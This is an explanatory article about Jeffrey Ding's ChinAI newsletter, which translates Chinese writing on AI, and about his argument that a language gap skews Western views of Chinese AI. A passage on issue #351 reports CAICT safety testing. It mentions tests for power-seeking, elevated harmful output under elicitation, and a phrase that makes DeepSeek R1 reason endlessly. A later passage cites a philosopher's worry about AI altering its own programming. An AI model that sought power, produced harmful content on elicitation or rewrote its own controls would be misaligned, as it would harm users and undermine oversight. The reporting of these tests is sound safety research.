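# Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter and the language gap in Western understanding of Chinese AI

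## How ChinAI began and what it argues

ChinAI is an English-language newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on artificial intelligence. Ding started it in early 2018, as a graduate student at Oxford, and has published it most weeks since. The audio edition, Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter*, had reached issue #350 by March 2026. In a typical issue he translates and summarises one Chinese text, such as a think-tank white paper or a magazine feature. Ding argues that people in China who work on AI follow what appears in English, while English speakers with opinions about Chinese AI seldom look at anything in Chinese and so often get it wrong.

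Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three, when his parents came to the University of Iowa for graduate school. In a podcast interview, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalled keeping up his Chinese through three hours of weekend classes in an apartment basement. He majored in Chinese at Iowa, spent a semester at Peking University, and then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. He told Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, that by "fluent" in Mandarin he meant he could put a text through Google Translate and correct the result. He is now an assistant professor at George Washington University, where he studies emerging technologies and international relations (Ding, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*).

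### An internship and a 500-page book

The newsletter began as a by-product of Ding's research for a report on China's AI development. While he was taking a master's degree in international relations, a new research group at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI, advertised for interns and listed Chinese among the preferred qualifications. He applied, got in and started work on the report. During his research, he kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had read.

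One of them was a book of some 500 pages by Tencent, the internet company that runs the messaging app WeChat, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry and information technology ministry. Renmin University Press published it in 2017 as *Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative*, according to *Syllabus*, a reading list on AI in China (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020). The book was on open sale and set out at length how Tencent and CAICT thought about AI strategy, but hardly anyone writing about that strategy in English had read it. Ding translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues. His colleagues liked the translations, he told McKinsey Global Institute, so he started sending a weekly email, which grew into a newsletter.

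In March 2018, Ding published *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a report organised around four beliefs he thought mistaken: that Chinese AI planning began with the national plan of 2017, that Beijing directs everything from the top, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that nobody in China discussed the ethics or safety of AI. Against the last of these, he cited the Tencent book, which discusses in detail the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference in California, and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. He added that other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed calls for regulation.

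That chapter illustrates what ChinAI went on to argue. Its Chinese authors had closely read a Californian document and written a response, but almost no one in California could have known about it. Palgrave Macmillan published an English edition, Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but the first copies appeared only in October 2020, about three years after the original.

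### The 2017 plan and the people already translating

Western interest in Chinese AI was new when Ding began, and a Chinese government plan had done much to create it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go. Two professors who advised the Chinese government called the match a "Sputnik moment". On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set goals for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030, when related industries were to be worth ten times as much.

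Ding complained that foreigners mistook the July 2017 plan for the start of Chinese investment in AI. He said in Tech Buzz China's *China AI with Jeff Ding* (2020) that the investment began earlier and that only "our attention to it started back then." Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan, and Hefei, an inland city with a strong speech-recognition company, had won national status for its "Speech Valley" in 2012.

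English readers could read the plan itself before ChinAI began. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) appeared on 1 August, twelve days after the State Council released the original. Four specialists, Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, translated it for DigiChina, a project of the Washington think tank New America that Stanford University later joined. Ding cited their version in his own report. Members of the same circle went on to translate the industry ministry's three-year action plan for AI and, later, a CAICT white paper on AI security, while Kania translated writing on military AI.

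ChinAI joined this group more as a partner than as a rival. In 2018, Ding and Triolo translated parts of an AI standards white paper for DigiChina. Tan's lecture to the standing committee of China's legislature, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018), ran first in ChinAI as a partial English version, and the translators then completed it for DigiChina. DigiChina's best-known work was on official documents. Ding was interested in those as well as in writing by bloggers, trade journalists and philosophers.

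### The founding bet

Ding gave his reason for this in a short statement that still serves as the description of *ChinAI Newsletter*. He grants that journalists and China specialists contribute on-the-ground reporting and background knowledge, but he bets that on many questions about Chinese AI, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", writing in Chinese. He says they can be found in government departments, think tanks, the traditional press, and "self-media", the Chinese term for independent online publishing such as public accounts on WeChat.

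It is fair to call this a bet, because it succeeds only to the extent that informed people write informatively in public. The statement is about who has knowledge on many issues, though not all, and those people may not publish what they know candidly. An engineer at a Chinese AI company may know more about that company than any foreign correspondent and still write nothing, or write only what the company likes.

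Ding told Wiblin and Harris that a German who wanted to understand Silicon Valley would not rely on *Der Spiegel*, which might have three people covering it, because American publications have far more. English-language reporting on Chinese AI is in *Der Spiegel*'s position. The analogy is mostly about the volume of coverage, and Ding still valued English-language sources. He put his own reading at roughly 60 per cent Mandarin and 40 per cent English, thought some of the best material was in English, and credited foreign correspondents with stories that censorship keeps out of Chinese media.

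### The language asymmetry

After a year of translating, Ding drew up five lessons. *MIT Technology Review* ran a version in April 2019, when he had published 48 issues. The first lesson was about language. According to the passage quoted in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence*, most Chinese researchers can read English, and Chinese versions of nearly all major Western research appear immediately, "but the reverse is not true".

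In a fuller version for the technology news site TechNode, Ding called this a "language asymmetry". He wrote that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western developments within a day or two. His examples were a report on malicious uses of AI, any breakthrough by DeepMind or OpenAI, and an opinion piece on human-centred AI by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He attributed the speed to competition among China's fast-growing science and technology media. He drew on three of these outlets himself, Xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and Jiqizhixin, and thought many such outlets had overtaken their Western counterparts in both content and scale.

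Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had pointed out the language gap years before Ding did, according to TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76* (2019). Ding's contribution was to address the gap in a weekly newsletter and to connect it to a second claim, that Western observers kept overrating Chinese AI.

### Four premises

In the 2019 article the asymmetry and the overrating are separate items on the list. Ding never quite says there that one causes the other; the reader joins them up. To get from "they read us and we don't read them" to "so we misjudge them" takes four premises:

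1. Chinese readers follow English-language sources on AI.
2. English-speaking readers do not follow Chinese-language ones.
3. The untranslated Chinese texts hold information that is not available in English.
4. Lacking that information leads English-speaking readers into error about Chinese AI.

They are not equally secure, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The evidence that Chinese readers follow English sources looks solid. It includes the fast translations, the Tencent book with its Californian principles, and Ding's account to Wiblin and Harris of Chinese strategists who thought in 2017 that they were behind because the Obama White House had issued three papers on AI the year before. Western observers, meanwhile, took the Chinese plan as proof that they themselves were behind. Ding did not measure how quickly translations appear. His "day or two" is the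 impression of someone who read these outlets constantly. It deserves considerable weight, but one could check it by taking a hundred English-language AI stories and recording when, if ever, each appeared in Chinese. Long delays would count against the premise, as would a habit of cutting politically awkward parts, since readers would then get only some of the source. The evidence also concerns researchers and the technology press, so we can infer little from it about what Chinese officials or the general public read.

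Taken literally, the claim that English speakers do not follow Chinese sources was already too strong in 2019. DigiChina had translated the national plan in twelve days, and Jiqizhixin had an English sister site, Synced, that published condensed translations of its articles. It is more plausible that most people who wrote about Chinese AI in English did not routinely look at Chinese material and depended on a handful of volunteers and specialists for what reached them. The neglected Tencent book is good evidence for this weaker claim, though it is a single case.

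Even the weaker version is less true than it was. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, runs a China AI Initiative that works from Chinese-language sources, and *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, the annual review from the newsletter ChinaTalk, includes its own translations. Machine translation matters even more. By early 2020 Ding was saying that someone who knew no Chinese could read the best English work, pick out a Chinese document and run it through an automated pipeline. Knowing which document to pick is now a bigger obstacle than the language. One way to test this would be to compare the share of Chinese-language sources in the footnotes of Western reports on Chinese AI from 2018 and from 2026. If the share has risen steeply, the asymmetry Ding described has partly disappeared, and ChinAI may deserve some of the credit.

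The quantity of Chinese writing cannot show whether the untranslated texts contain anything new, because a thousand articles a day might repeat company press releases that Reuters has already covered. The premise that they do holds only if particular texts contain facts that an English reader could not have found elsewhere at the time. One example is an essay Ding relied on in 2019, which reported what Tencent's own staff told a Chinese investor about the company's algorithms. The premise would fail if a search of the English-language press from the same month usually turned up the same facts, or if the facts found only in Chinese usually proved false. The second possibility deserves more attention than it tends to get.

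The remaining claim, that ignorance causes error, is the most important to the argument and the hardest to test. It would be supported by evidence that people correct a mistake after reading a translation, or that analysts who read Chinese make fewer mistakes than equally well-informed analysts who do not. How much a text can correct also depends on the mistake. One serious Chinese discussion of AI safety is enough to disprove the belief that nobody in China discusses the subject, but no single text can settle whether China is winning an arms race, and people disagree about what winning would be.

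The national plan is an awkward case for the language-gap argument. Its drafters wrote that China still lagged the developed countries, with deficiencies in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and DigiChina's English translation from August 2017 included all of this. Yet two years later, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) still opened by citing the conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world in AI. People who believed that had access to an English translation of at least the most important document. They may not have read it, or they may have read the targets for 2030 and skipped the deficiencies.

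In 2019 Ding claimed that ignorance led Westerners to overrate Chinese AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that, according to ChinaTalk, made many in Silicon Valley rethink their faith in American dominance. Models from Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax followed. Chinese laboratories now make the best open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and trail the strongest American systems by some months. R1 surprised people because they had underrated China. Unread Chinese sources may well lead to errors in both directions, but that theory is looser than Ding's 2019 claim and much harder to disprove.

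Ding thought the language gap accounted for a significant share of Western error about Chinese AI, though he did not say how large a share. In the TechNode article, he attributed some of the exaggeration of Chinese capabilities to media sensationalism and some to interest groups that overstated them on purpose. He called misunderstanding of what Chinese companies were doing technically "another significant factor", and this is the only one of the three that translation could be expected to cure. A year later he told Wiblin and Harris that interest groups have a standing incentive to announce that their country is falling behind, because the announcement brings in funding. Better access to Chinese documents will not deter these groups, and they may find useful quotations in them.

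## How issues are made and which Chinese sources they use

Ding picks the Chinese texts that ChinAI brings to English readers, and every so often he asks readers to help him choose. In an Around the Horn issue, named after an American sports-talk show, he previews ten Chinese articles, each with a link to the original and a line about the outlet. He explains the rules in issue #365, *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from the summer of 2026. All ten articles come from a scan of his "usual sources" and are about a week old at most. Readers vote by replying to the email or leaving a comment, and the winner becomes the feature translation, the main item in the next issue. Votes from paying subscribers count extra.

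Two readers voted in the public comments on that issue. Both liked a report on companion robots, which customers tend to abandon within a month, and an essay arguing that American AI companies have become almost sovereign powers. One also supported a lecture on education, but admitted to bias after taking a course with the lecturer. Most of the other votes presumably arrive by email, so the comments are a poor measure of turnout.

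Ding had held 26 rounds of voting by #365, about one for every fourteen issues, and in other weeks he chooses alone. For #372, *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026), he picked an investigation by the business outlet LatePost because people at his talks kept asking him about Chinese robots.

### Issue #351 from start to finish

Ding sent out issue #350, the 24th Around the Horn, on 9 March 2026, according to his archive page. Readers chose an item about CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which was opening its first AI safety tests of the year. ChinAI covered it a week later in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

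CAICT's announcement contained little beyond an invitation for Chinese companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. Ding listed five of the planned tests that interested him, including one for AI smartphones and one on how much coding an AI does autonomously. Readers had chosen the subject, but for the feature translation Ding substituted a longer CAICT report from November 2025 that reviewed earlier tests.

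Under the heading "Context", Ding gave the report's background. CAICT had launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, which he covered in issue #261. In the summer of 2025, he had compared three Chinese safety evaluations and found that CAICT was by far the best at publishing regular updates. He credited this partly to CAICT's work with an industry alliance that gets companies to take part.

The "Key Takeaways" section came next, and most subscribers probably read it instead of the full document. In July 2025 CAICT had assessed 15 models for the risks they posed when writing code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Ding complained that CAICT had withheld the model names for most of its results.

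He also highlighted findings about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group found that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes in DeepSeek's R1 fell into sensitive categories. One unnamed Chinese model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200 per cent higher when testers tried to elicit it. Researchers at Peking University had found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" or strings of random characters could make R1 reason endlessly. Ding linked to coverage of that flaw on a Chinese cybersecurity site.

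The complete translation is in a Google Doc that anyone with the link can open. In the early issues, Ding thanked readers who commented on these documents and said he hoped to build a community around them. Sharing the full translation lets specialists check his summary against a much longer English text. Ding himself has not always finished the source before publishing; in #351, he admitted that he had got through only half of the 40-page report and promised to come back to it.

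The issue ended with "Four to Forward", a regular list of four links, one marked "must-read" and three "should-read". All four were in English this time. One was a long interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor, about how experts shaped China's rules on generative AI, and another was a paper on destructive price competition in Chinese industry. The other two, unrelated to Chinese AI, were a feature on the Internet Archive, which Ding uses every week, and a critique of how a Netflix film portrays nuclear escalation.

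CAICT continued its testing, and its results for AI agents in the second quarter of 2026 were among the ten candidates in #365. Ding wrote in his preview that the agents' content was generally under control, apart from some hallucination, but that they showed high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas.

### Contributors, money and readers

For the first year or so, Ding did nearly all the translating himself. In *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), issue #73 of ChinAI, he writes that severe neck pain in 2018 made him realise he could not keep producing 10,000-word translations every week, so he began to rely on other people. By then more than 100 readers were paying for the newsletter, and he said a good part of their fees went to contributors.

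The contributor to #73, who asked to remain anonymous, attended the academy's conference in Beijing and sent back notes, extracts from speeches and translated slides, so the issue was closer to reporting than to translating a published text. Ding added a more sceptical section of his own. The academy's dean had said that it released the world's largest object-detection dataset, a collection of images for training software to recognise objects. Ding looked up the paper that introduced the dataset and found that the work came from Megvii, a facial-recognition company, and that the academy was only one of three funders. He suspected that the academy's contribution to leading research was mostly public relations. He had good grounds for doubting the dean's claim about the dataset, though the academy did later build large models of its own, including Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021.

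Ding calls his funding a "tipping model" and compares it to the *Guardian*'s and Wikipedia's. Everyone receives the same issues, and those who can afford to pay do so voluntarily. Paying readers have received small privileges, namely the heavier vote and, in 2019, access to a document sorting all the translations by category.

The newsletter's audience has grown steadily. The USCC, a congressional commission on US–China relations, listed more than 4,000 subscribers in its biography of Ding for a June 2019 hearing. The newsletter passed 10,000 in 2022, when ChinAI #184 also reported more than 180 paying subscribers, less than 2% of the total. The USCC put the total at more than 12,000 for a second hearing in February 2023. Ding gives a figure of more than 17,000 on an undated page that also lists his September 2023 Senate testimony. These figures count email addresses, and they probably all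 come from Ding.

The latest issue as of 24 August 2026 was #372, an average of about five issues every six weeks since early 2018. Ding published almost weekly in the spring of 2026, with eleven issues in the twelve weeks from 9 March, missing only one week, at the end of March. The total number of posts is slightly higher than the issue count. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counted 364 posts by Ding when the latest issue was #360.

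### What kinds of source

Around the Horn gives a rough idea of what Ding reads, because he describes the source of every entry. The table below classifies the twenty entries in #365 and *Around the Horn (21st episode)* (#326, late summer 2025).

| Type of source | #326 | #365 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and business media | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Think tank (CAICT every time) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Essay or lecture by an academic | 0 | 2 | 2 |
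| General news and feature reporting | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Individual commentator's account | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Government or company document | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sample is small. It covers only two of 26 rounds and consists of candidates, most of which Ding never translated in full. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Huxiu, for example, counts here as technology media but publishes contributions from its users alongside its own articles. Still, the trade press clearly dominates. Even the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, a government document, made the list through an analysis on the technology site Jiqizhixin.

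The low count for individual commentators also depends on how self-media is defined. Only one source, a column by a former deputy editor at *The Beijing News*, fits the narrow definition of one person with an account, but nearly all of them count if the term covers anything on a WeChat public account. Ding's audio edition lists nine Chinese articles from the round-up in #358, and eight of the links lead to WeChat, including those for CAICT's test results and a *People's Daily* commentary. Because official newspapers and individual bloggers both publish there, a foreign reader can learn little about a source from the platform alone. Ding's line on each outlet provides some of that information.

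In 2018, Ding devoted all of issue #14, *The Bostrom of China?*, to a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The issue's title refers to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. A friend had passed the essay on to Ding. He had never heard of Zhao, so he asked a professor of political philosophy, who said Zhao was very influential in China.

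In the near term, Zhao worries about a paradox involving self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem. He also worries about unemployment, where he thinks Marx failed to foresee high technology, and fears AI weapons and the prospect that AI will estrange people from one another. In the longer term, he regards superintelligence as a threat to human existence and sets conditions for making it safe. Energy would have to be practically unlimited, so that people and machines had no reason to compete for it. An AI system would need a built-in bomb that destroyed it if it tried to alter its own programming. The world would also need a new kind of political order that includes everyone, which Zhao calls *tianxia* ("all under heaven").

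Ding used the essay, like the Tencent book before it, to counter what he called the "fiction" that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics. The essay would be weak evidence of how widely Chinese engineers or officials shared Zhao's fears, even with the professor's testimony about Zhao's standing among philosophers.

**Company material.** Issue #11, also from 2018, is about companies selling to the police in Xinjiang, the region where China has built an extensive system to surveil Uyghurs. In *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang*, Ding translated articles about a security fair held in Urumqi in August 2017. Megvii featured prominently at the fair and had apparently become an official technical support unit for the regional police's video laboratory. Bitmain, best known for its bitcoin-mining machines, was also eager to help, and one of its directors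 praised Xinjiang's position on the new Silk Road.

Texts like these are useful because companies advertise their work in them. Megvii's pitch to police buyers about its work in Xinjiang was publicly available in Chinese. The pitch doesn't show whether the systems worked as promised, and Ding himself remarked that it is hard to tell what happens at trade shows. The United States put Megvii on its export blacklist in October 2019, citing its role in the repression in Xinjiang.

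**The business press.** For issue #184, Ding translated an article from Caijing ELaw, a WeChat account on internet governance that belongs to *Caijing*, a magazine known for investigative work. The article is about why Chinese technology companies treat programmers as old at 35. It starts with Yang Xi, a 38-year-old whose video about his negotiated resignation had gone viral. According to the article, older programmers write better code, but they have families, cannot keep up the overtime and find new technologies harder to learn. A former head of recruitment at Huawei adds that they have few senior posts to move up to. Colleagues joke about leaving to drive for Didi, the ride-hailing company, and Yang had been picking up Didi passengers on his commute since 2017.

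The article supports its anecdotes with figures from Maimai, a professional networking site, which reported in April 2022 that over 40 per cent of people past 35 who left big technology companies went to smaller firms, and that 38.2 per cent started their own. A labour researcher points out that civil service recruiters also turn away older applicants, but the internet industry attracts more attention. Of the examples here, this article is the closest to independent reporting, with named sources who disagree with their employers. It also has little to do with who is winning in AI, which may be why English-language coverage of Chinese AI seldom dealt with such topics.

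In May 2026 Ding published issue #357, on AI surveillance in Chinese universities. Its main translation is a first-person account titled "Under the Camera's Gaze, I Changed from a University Lecturer into a 'Performer'". He had used a similar source in issue #334, *How AI is "Transforming" a Chinese University's Humanities Program*, in which a sociology professor called Qiaoqiao describes how her good but not elite university is coping with AI. Readers had voted for that article, which pleasantly surprised Ding because they usually pick the most technical one. A lecturer can describe what it is like to teach in front of a camera, but she cannot tell from her own classroom how many universities have installed them.

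### Safety, security and big factories

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers tend to use "safety" when discussing harm that a system causes by accident or through its own behaviour, and "security" when discussing attackers. Anyone translating a CAICT report has to work out which meaning is intended, sometimes several times in a sentence.

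Ding usually prints both "safety" and "security". He calls CAICT's document an "AI Safety/Security Research Report", and he used the same slash in the title of ChinAI #343, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The slash is clumsy, but either word alone would be misleading. CAICT's original 2024 benchmark had headings such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which a Californian AI lab might also use. Its tests also cover attacks on models and "content security", which in China includes keeping politically forbidden material out of the answers. "Safety" alone would make CAICT sound like an institute that worries about runaway AI, while "security" alone would make it sound like a censor or a cybersecurity agency. Ding does not use the slash everywhere. He writes "AI safety benchmark" for the whole programme and "content security risk" for the R1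 finding, presumably because the meaning is clear from context.

*Dachang* (大厂), the ordinary Chinese term for a big technology company, literally means "big factory". Ding translated it as "big tech companies" in the title of the feature in #184 and explained the literal meaning in his summary. In the article, the labour researcher Xia Bingqing says that as the internet industry became more centralised, its work became as standardised and repetitive as an assembly line's, and Ding's summary traces the term to this trend. The term may have another origin, since 厂 is also short for a word meaning "manufacturer" or "vendor". In English, "Big Tech" brings to mind monopoly and political influence. The article is about exhausted programmers, one of whom likens his job to moving bricks, and it loses some of its point without the reference to a factory.

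In the Xinjiang issue, by contrast, Ding put his translation of an official slogan in quotation marks and included the Chinese characters. Both companies had used the slogan, *changzhi jiu'an* (长治久安), which he translated as "long-term peace and stability". His treatment makes it easier to see that the companies were repeating the Party's language for its policy in Xinjiang, rather than Ding describing the policy himself.

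### What the method leaves out

Ding chooses the candidates for Around the Horn by scanning outlets he already follows, and readers vote only among those candidates, so the vote cannot correct for the limits of his selection. The twenty entries in the table come from sixteen outlets, which is a fairly wide range, but CAICT and the technology site Leiphone appear in both issues. Ding raised this worry himself in #184, writing that newsletters with one dominant voice, often a man's, can do harm if they grow too big.

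Ding also says he prefers "slow news" and "unsexy" subjects that will not draw a crowd. His four favourite issues from the year before #184 were about jokes at the expense of failed AI, a badly specified AI wolf that went viral, an online group resisting dependence on technology, and a white paper on computing power. How often a subject appears in the archive is therefore a poor guide to how much people in China talk about it. Someone who read only ChinAI would probably overestimate how much time Chinese readers spend on white papers, for example.

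Because of censorship, Ding can translate only what writers have dared to publish and platforms have left online. That still includes plenty of criticism. The twenty entries include complaints about start-ups with thousands of users and almost no paying customers, and a field test of how facial-recognition cameras at tourist sites affect privacy. But going by Ding's summaries, none of the entries attacks the central leadership or its AI policy. This gap is harder to notice because the articles are so frank about companies. CAICT's anonymous test results are a milder case of the same problem. The state think tank knows which models did badly but left out their names, so no translation can supply them.

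One person can also miss things. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, issue #315, Ding checked whether three Chinese organisations had kept up the safety benchmarks they had launched. He concluded that CAICT's had shrunk, because its May 2025 update dealt only with hallucination, and he repeated the point in #343. He retracted it in #351 after finding detailed assessments of coding models that he had overlooked. Other English-language coverage of CAICT's work provides some protection against such mistakes. The newsletter AI Safety in China also covered CAICT's evaluation of coding models, and it later described a new version of the benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, as the most comprehensive overhaul so far.

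## What the translations showed and how Ding's judgements held up

Five of Ding's examples are detailed enough to test whether Chinese texts contain facts that English readers lack. In each, he compared a Chinese text with something many English speakers believed at the time.

### Five Chinese texts

**Tencent.** In 2018 English-language news outlets reported that China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, interviewed Tencent insiders about what the company was actually doing, and Ding summarised the resulting essay for TechNode. Li reported that Tencent's algorithms "still give a very imprecise profile of users". Tencent's departments each held their own customer data and treated it as private property. The department that ran WeChat's advertising algorithms could not see the WeChat team's data. Li also thought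 that "pitifully few" engineers worked full-time improving algorithms.

This is the best of the early examples, because an outsider could hardly have worked it out from Tencent's accounts. Ding's claim that few other people were looking at the technical side is an impression, not based on a count. The essay is consistent with the headlines, since a company can spend heavily on AI and achieve little with it. Tencent has since built its own large language model, Hunyuan, so Li's account is now out of date.

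An article on Huxiu argued that "Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI". Its author complained that China's four giants (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei) had promoted a top-heavy industry in which few companies made chips or deep-learning frameworks, the software engineers use to build models. The industry did depend on foreign software. Ding told the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023 that only about 3 per cent of computer-vision researchers and students in a 2021 survey said they would use a Chinese framework.

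The headline now looks wrong. It dismissed Alibaba, among other companies, but Alibaba's Qwen models had passed three billion downloads by August 2026, according to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *China’s AI Academics turned Super Entrepreneurs (part 2)*. The complaint about chips remained accurate for longer. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, found in July 2025 that Chinese AI chips still performed worse than Nvidia's.

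Ding disputed the belief that Chinese people don't care about privacy, and his modest conclusion has held up. He first cited the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, which belongs to the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* and had assessed the transparency of privacy policies on 1,550 websites and apps. This evidence was indirect, because the centre examined companies' policies and not what the public wanted. Ding had better evidence by 2023. He had translated Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University professor who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro, and he pointed to public resistance when officials kept using health codes after Covid controls wound down. He added that Chinese discussions of privacy focus more on practical harms, such as someone emptying a bank account, than on privacy as a civil right.

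Early in 2025, several English-language reports described Chinese hospitals, local governments and the military adopting DeepSeek's models. In ChinAI #348, *China's Compute Year in Review*, Ding complained that few people had asked how they were doing it. They were using "all-in-one machines", servers that vendors sold with a model already installed.

He translated a review of the year by Yilun Liu of Leiphone, who reported that the boom in these machines had lasted four months. Some machines ran only distilled models, which are smaller and weaker imitations of the original. Owners struggled to update the software without buying new hardware. Many vendors wanted a quick sale, and many buyers wanted good publicity. Companies that looked into maintaining a machine often gave up because they lacked the skills. Liu wrote that actual sales had become scarce, even for cloud providers. These findings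 mattered to anyone who had counted announcements as adoption, but #348 came out about a year after the reports it corrected.

In #372, Ding used a LatePost investigation to counter the belief that China has an advantage in "embodied AI" (AI that controls robots). Its three reporters described a company valued at over 20 billion yuan whose robot spent 15 minutes folding a towel and didn't finish. At a bearing factory, they watched another robot take 70 seconds to move one bearing from a tray to a bin.

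The reporters also traced where the money came from. A state-owned company buys a stake in a robot maker, sets up a joint venture with it to collect training data, and then buys its robots for the new facility. In one company's prospectus, four of the five largest customers were local governments or state-linked bodies. Unitree, the best-known Chinese robot maker, earned more than 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue from research and less than 10 per cent from industrial uses, half of which was for corporate tours. One data facility that had bought 80 million yuan's worth of robots resold some of them to schools.

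ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), an English-language digest of Chinese technology articles, had already noted a Chinese report on what was blocking the sale of embodied AI. But LatePost's account of who was buying the robots, and why, is much more specific.

### From one company to a whole country

Ding drew broader conclusions than his sources did. Li had described one company, but in the same 2019 article Ding wrote that Western observers "consistently overinflate Chinese AI capabilities". That June, in his first testimony to the USCC, he argued that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI.

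He was still making this argument four years later. He told *Asterisk* that the most common misconception was overestimation, citing Wu Dao 2.0, a large Chinese model that foreigners had treated as a milestone and then forgotten. He and a co-author had reviewed 26 Chinese language models and found that Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He thought the best Chinese laboratories were under too much commercial pressure to experiment. He also hadn't seen any of them publish work on training a language model with human feedback, the technique that had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT.

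In 2023 he also wrote *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* for *Foreign Affairs* with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. They claimed that in large language models China "trails years, not months" behind its competitors. Ding repeated this to the Senate intelligence committee that September in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023). He said Chinese laboratories were behind because they waited for Western ones to open up new approaches, were constrained by censorship, and lacked good Chinese-language training data. Chips were another obstacle. Of the Chinese models whose hardware he and Xiao could identify, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones.

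Ding used the claim to answer opponents of AI regulation in the United States, who were warning that regulation would let China race ahead. He told the senators that this warning did not "hold water" and recommended that they keep calm.

### The diffusion deficit

Most of Ding's Senate testimony was about diffusion, his term for the spread of a technology through a country's economy, which he distinguishes from its invention. A country with a "diffusion deficit" is good at inventing technologies but poor at spreading them. His main historical example is the Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists but struggled to get their advances into use. By contrast, the United States in the late nineteenth century invented relatively little but was very good at applying European chemistry. Ding argues that long-term growth depends more on diffusion than on invention, and that people who count patents,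 papers and research budgets will therefore overrate China.

To measure the deficit, he sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's annual ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. For example, he counted the quality of a country's top three universities as innovation, and links between businesses and universities as diffusion. He then averaged China's rank in each group. The table below combines these averages with other figures from his testimony.

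| Measure | Year of data | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank on innovation indicators | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank on diffusion indicators | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Share of firms using cloud computing | 2018 | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

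The last row is meant to show how many universities can train ordinary AI engineers, who adapt existing models to particular jobs. Ding had given *Asterisk* different figures three months earlier, about 100 Chinese universities and 400 American ones. The United States is far ahead on either count, but the figures evidently depend on the counting method.

According to Ding, mobile payments spread very quickly in China because they had no established credit card system to displace, and high-speed rail did so because the state invested heavily in it. Consumers can also start using a payment app without training. But cloud computing, industrial software and factory robots require skilled staff and years of gradual adjustment, and he expected the same of AI.

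That expectation is the weakest part of the argument. All the data in the table predate ChatGPT, and they measure technologies that resemble AI in some ways, or the conditions for adopting it, rather than AI use itself. Ding also sorted the indicators himself. Still, the difference between 13.8 and 47.2 is so large that moving a few indicators from one group to the other probably wouldn't remove it.

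One of the two recent translations, Liu's account of the all-in-one machines, fits Ding's thesis closely. A good model was available, but buyers lacked the skills to keep it running. The other, the robot investigation, fits much less well, even though Ding introduced it as an answer to people who question the thesis. No factory in any country would want a robot that needs 70 seconds to move a bearing. LatePost's reporters had found an immature technology with inflated valuations. That is a good reason to doubt that China has an advantage in robots, but it is weak evidence of how well China spreads technologies that work.

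### DeepSeek and "years, not months"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok wrote that R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and that DeepSeek's earlier V3 matched GPT-4o, both at a small fraction of the price. OpenAI had first shown o1 publicly in September 2024, so DeepSeek had caught up in about four months. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 18 per cent, erasing $589 billion in market value.

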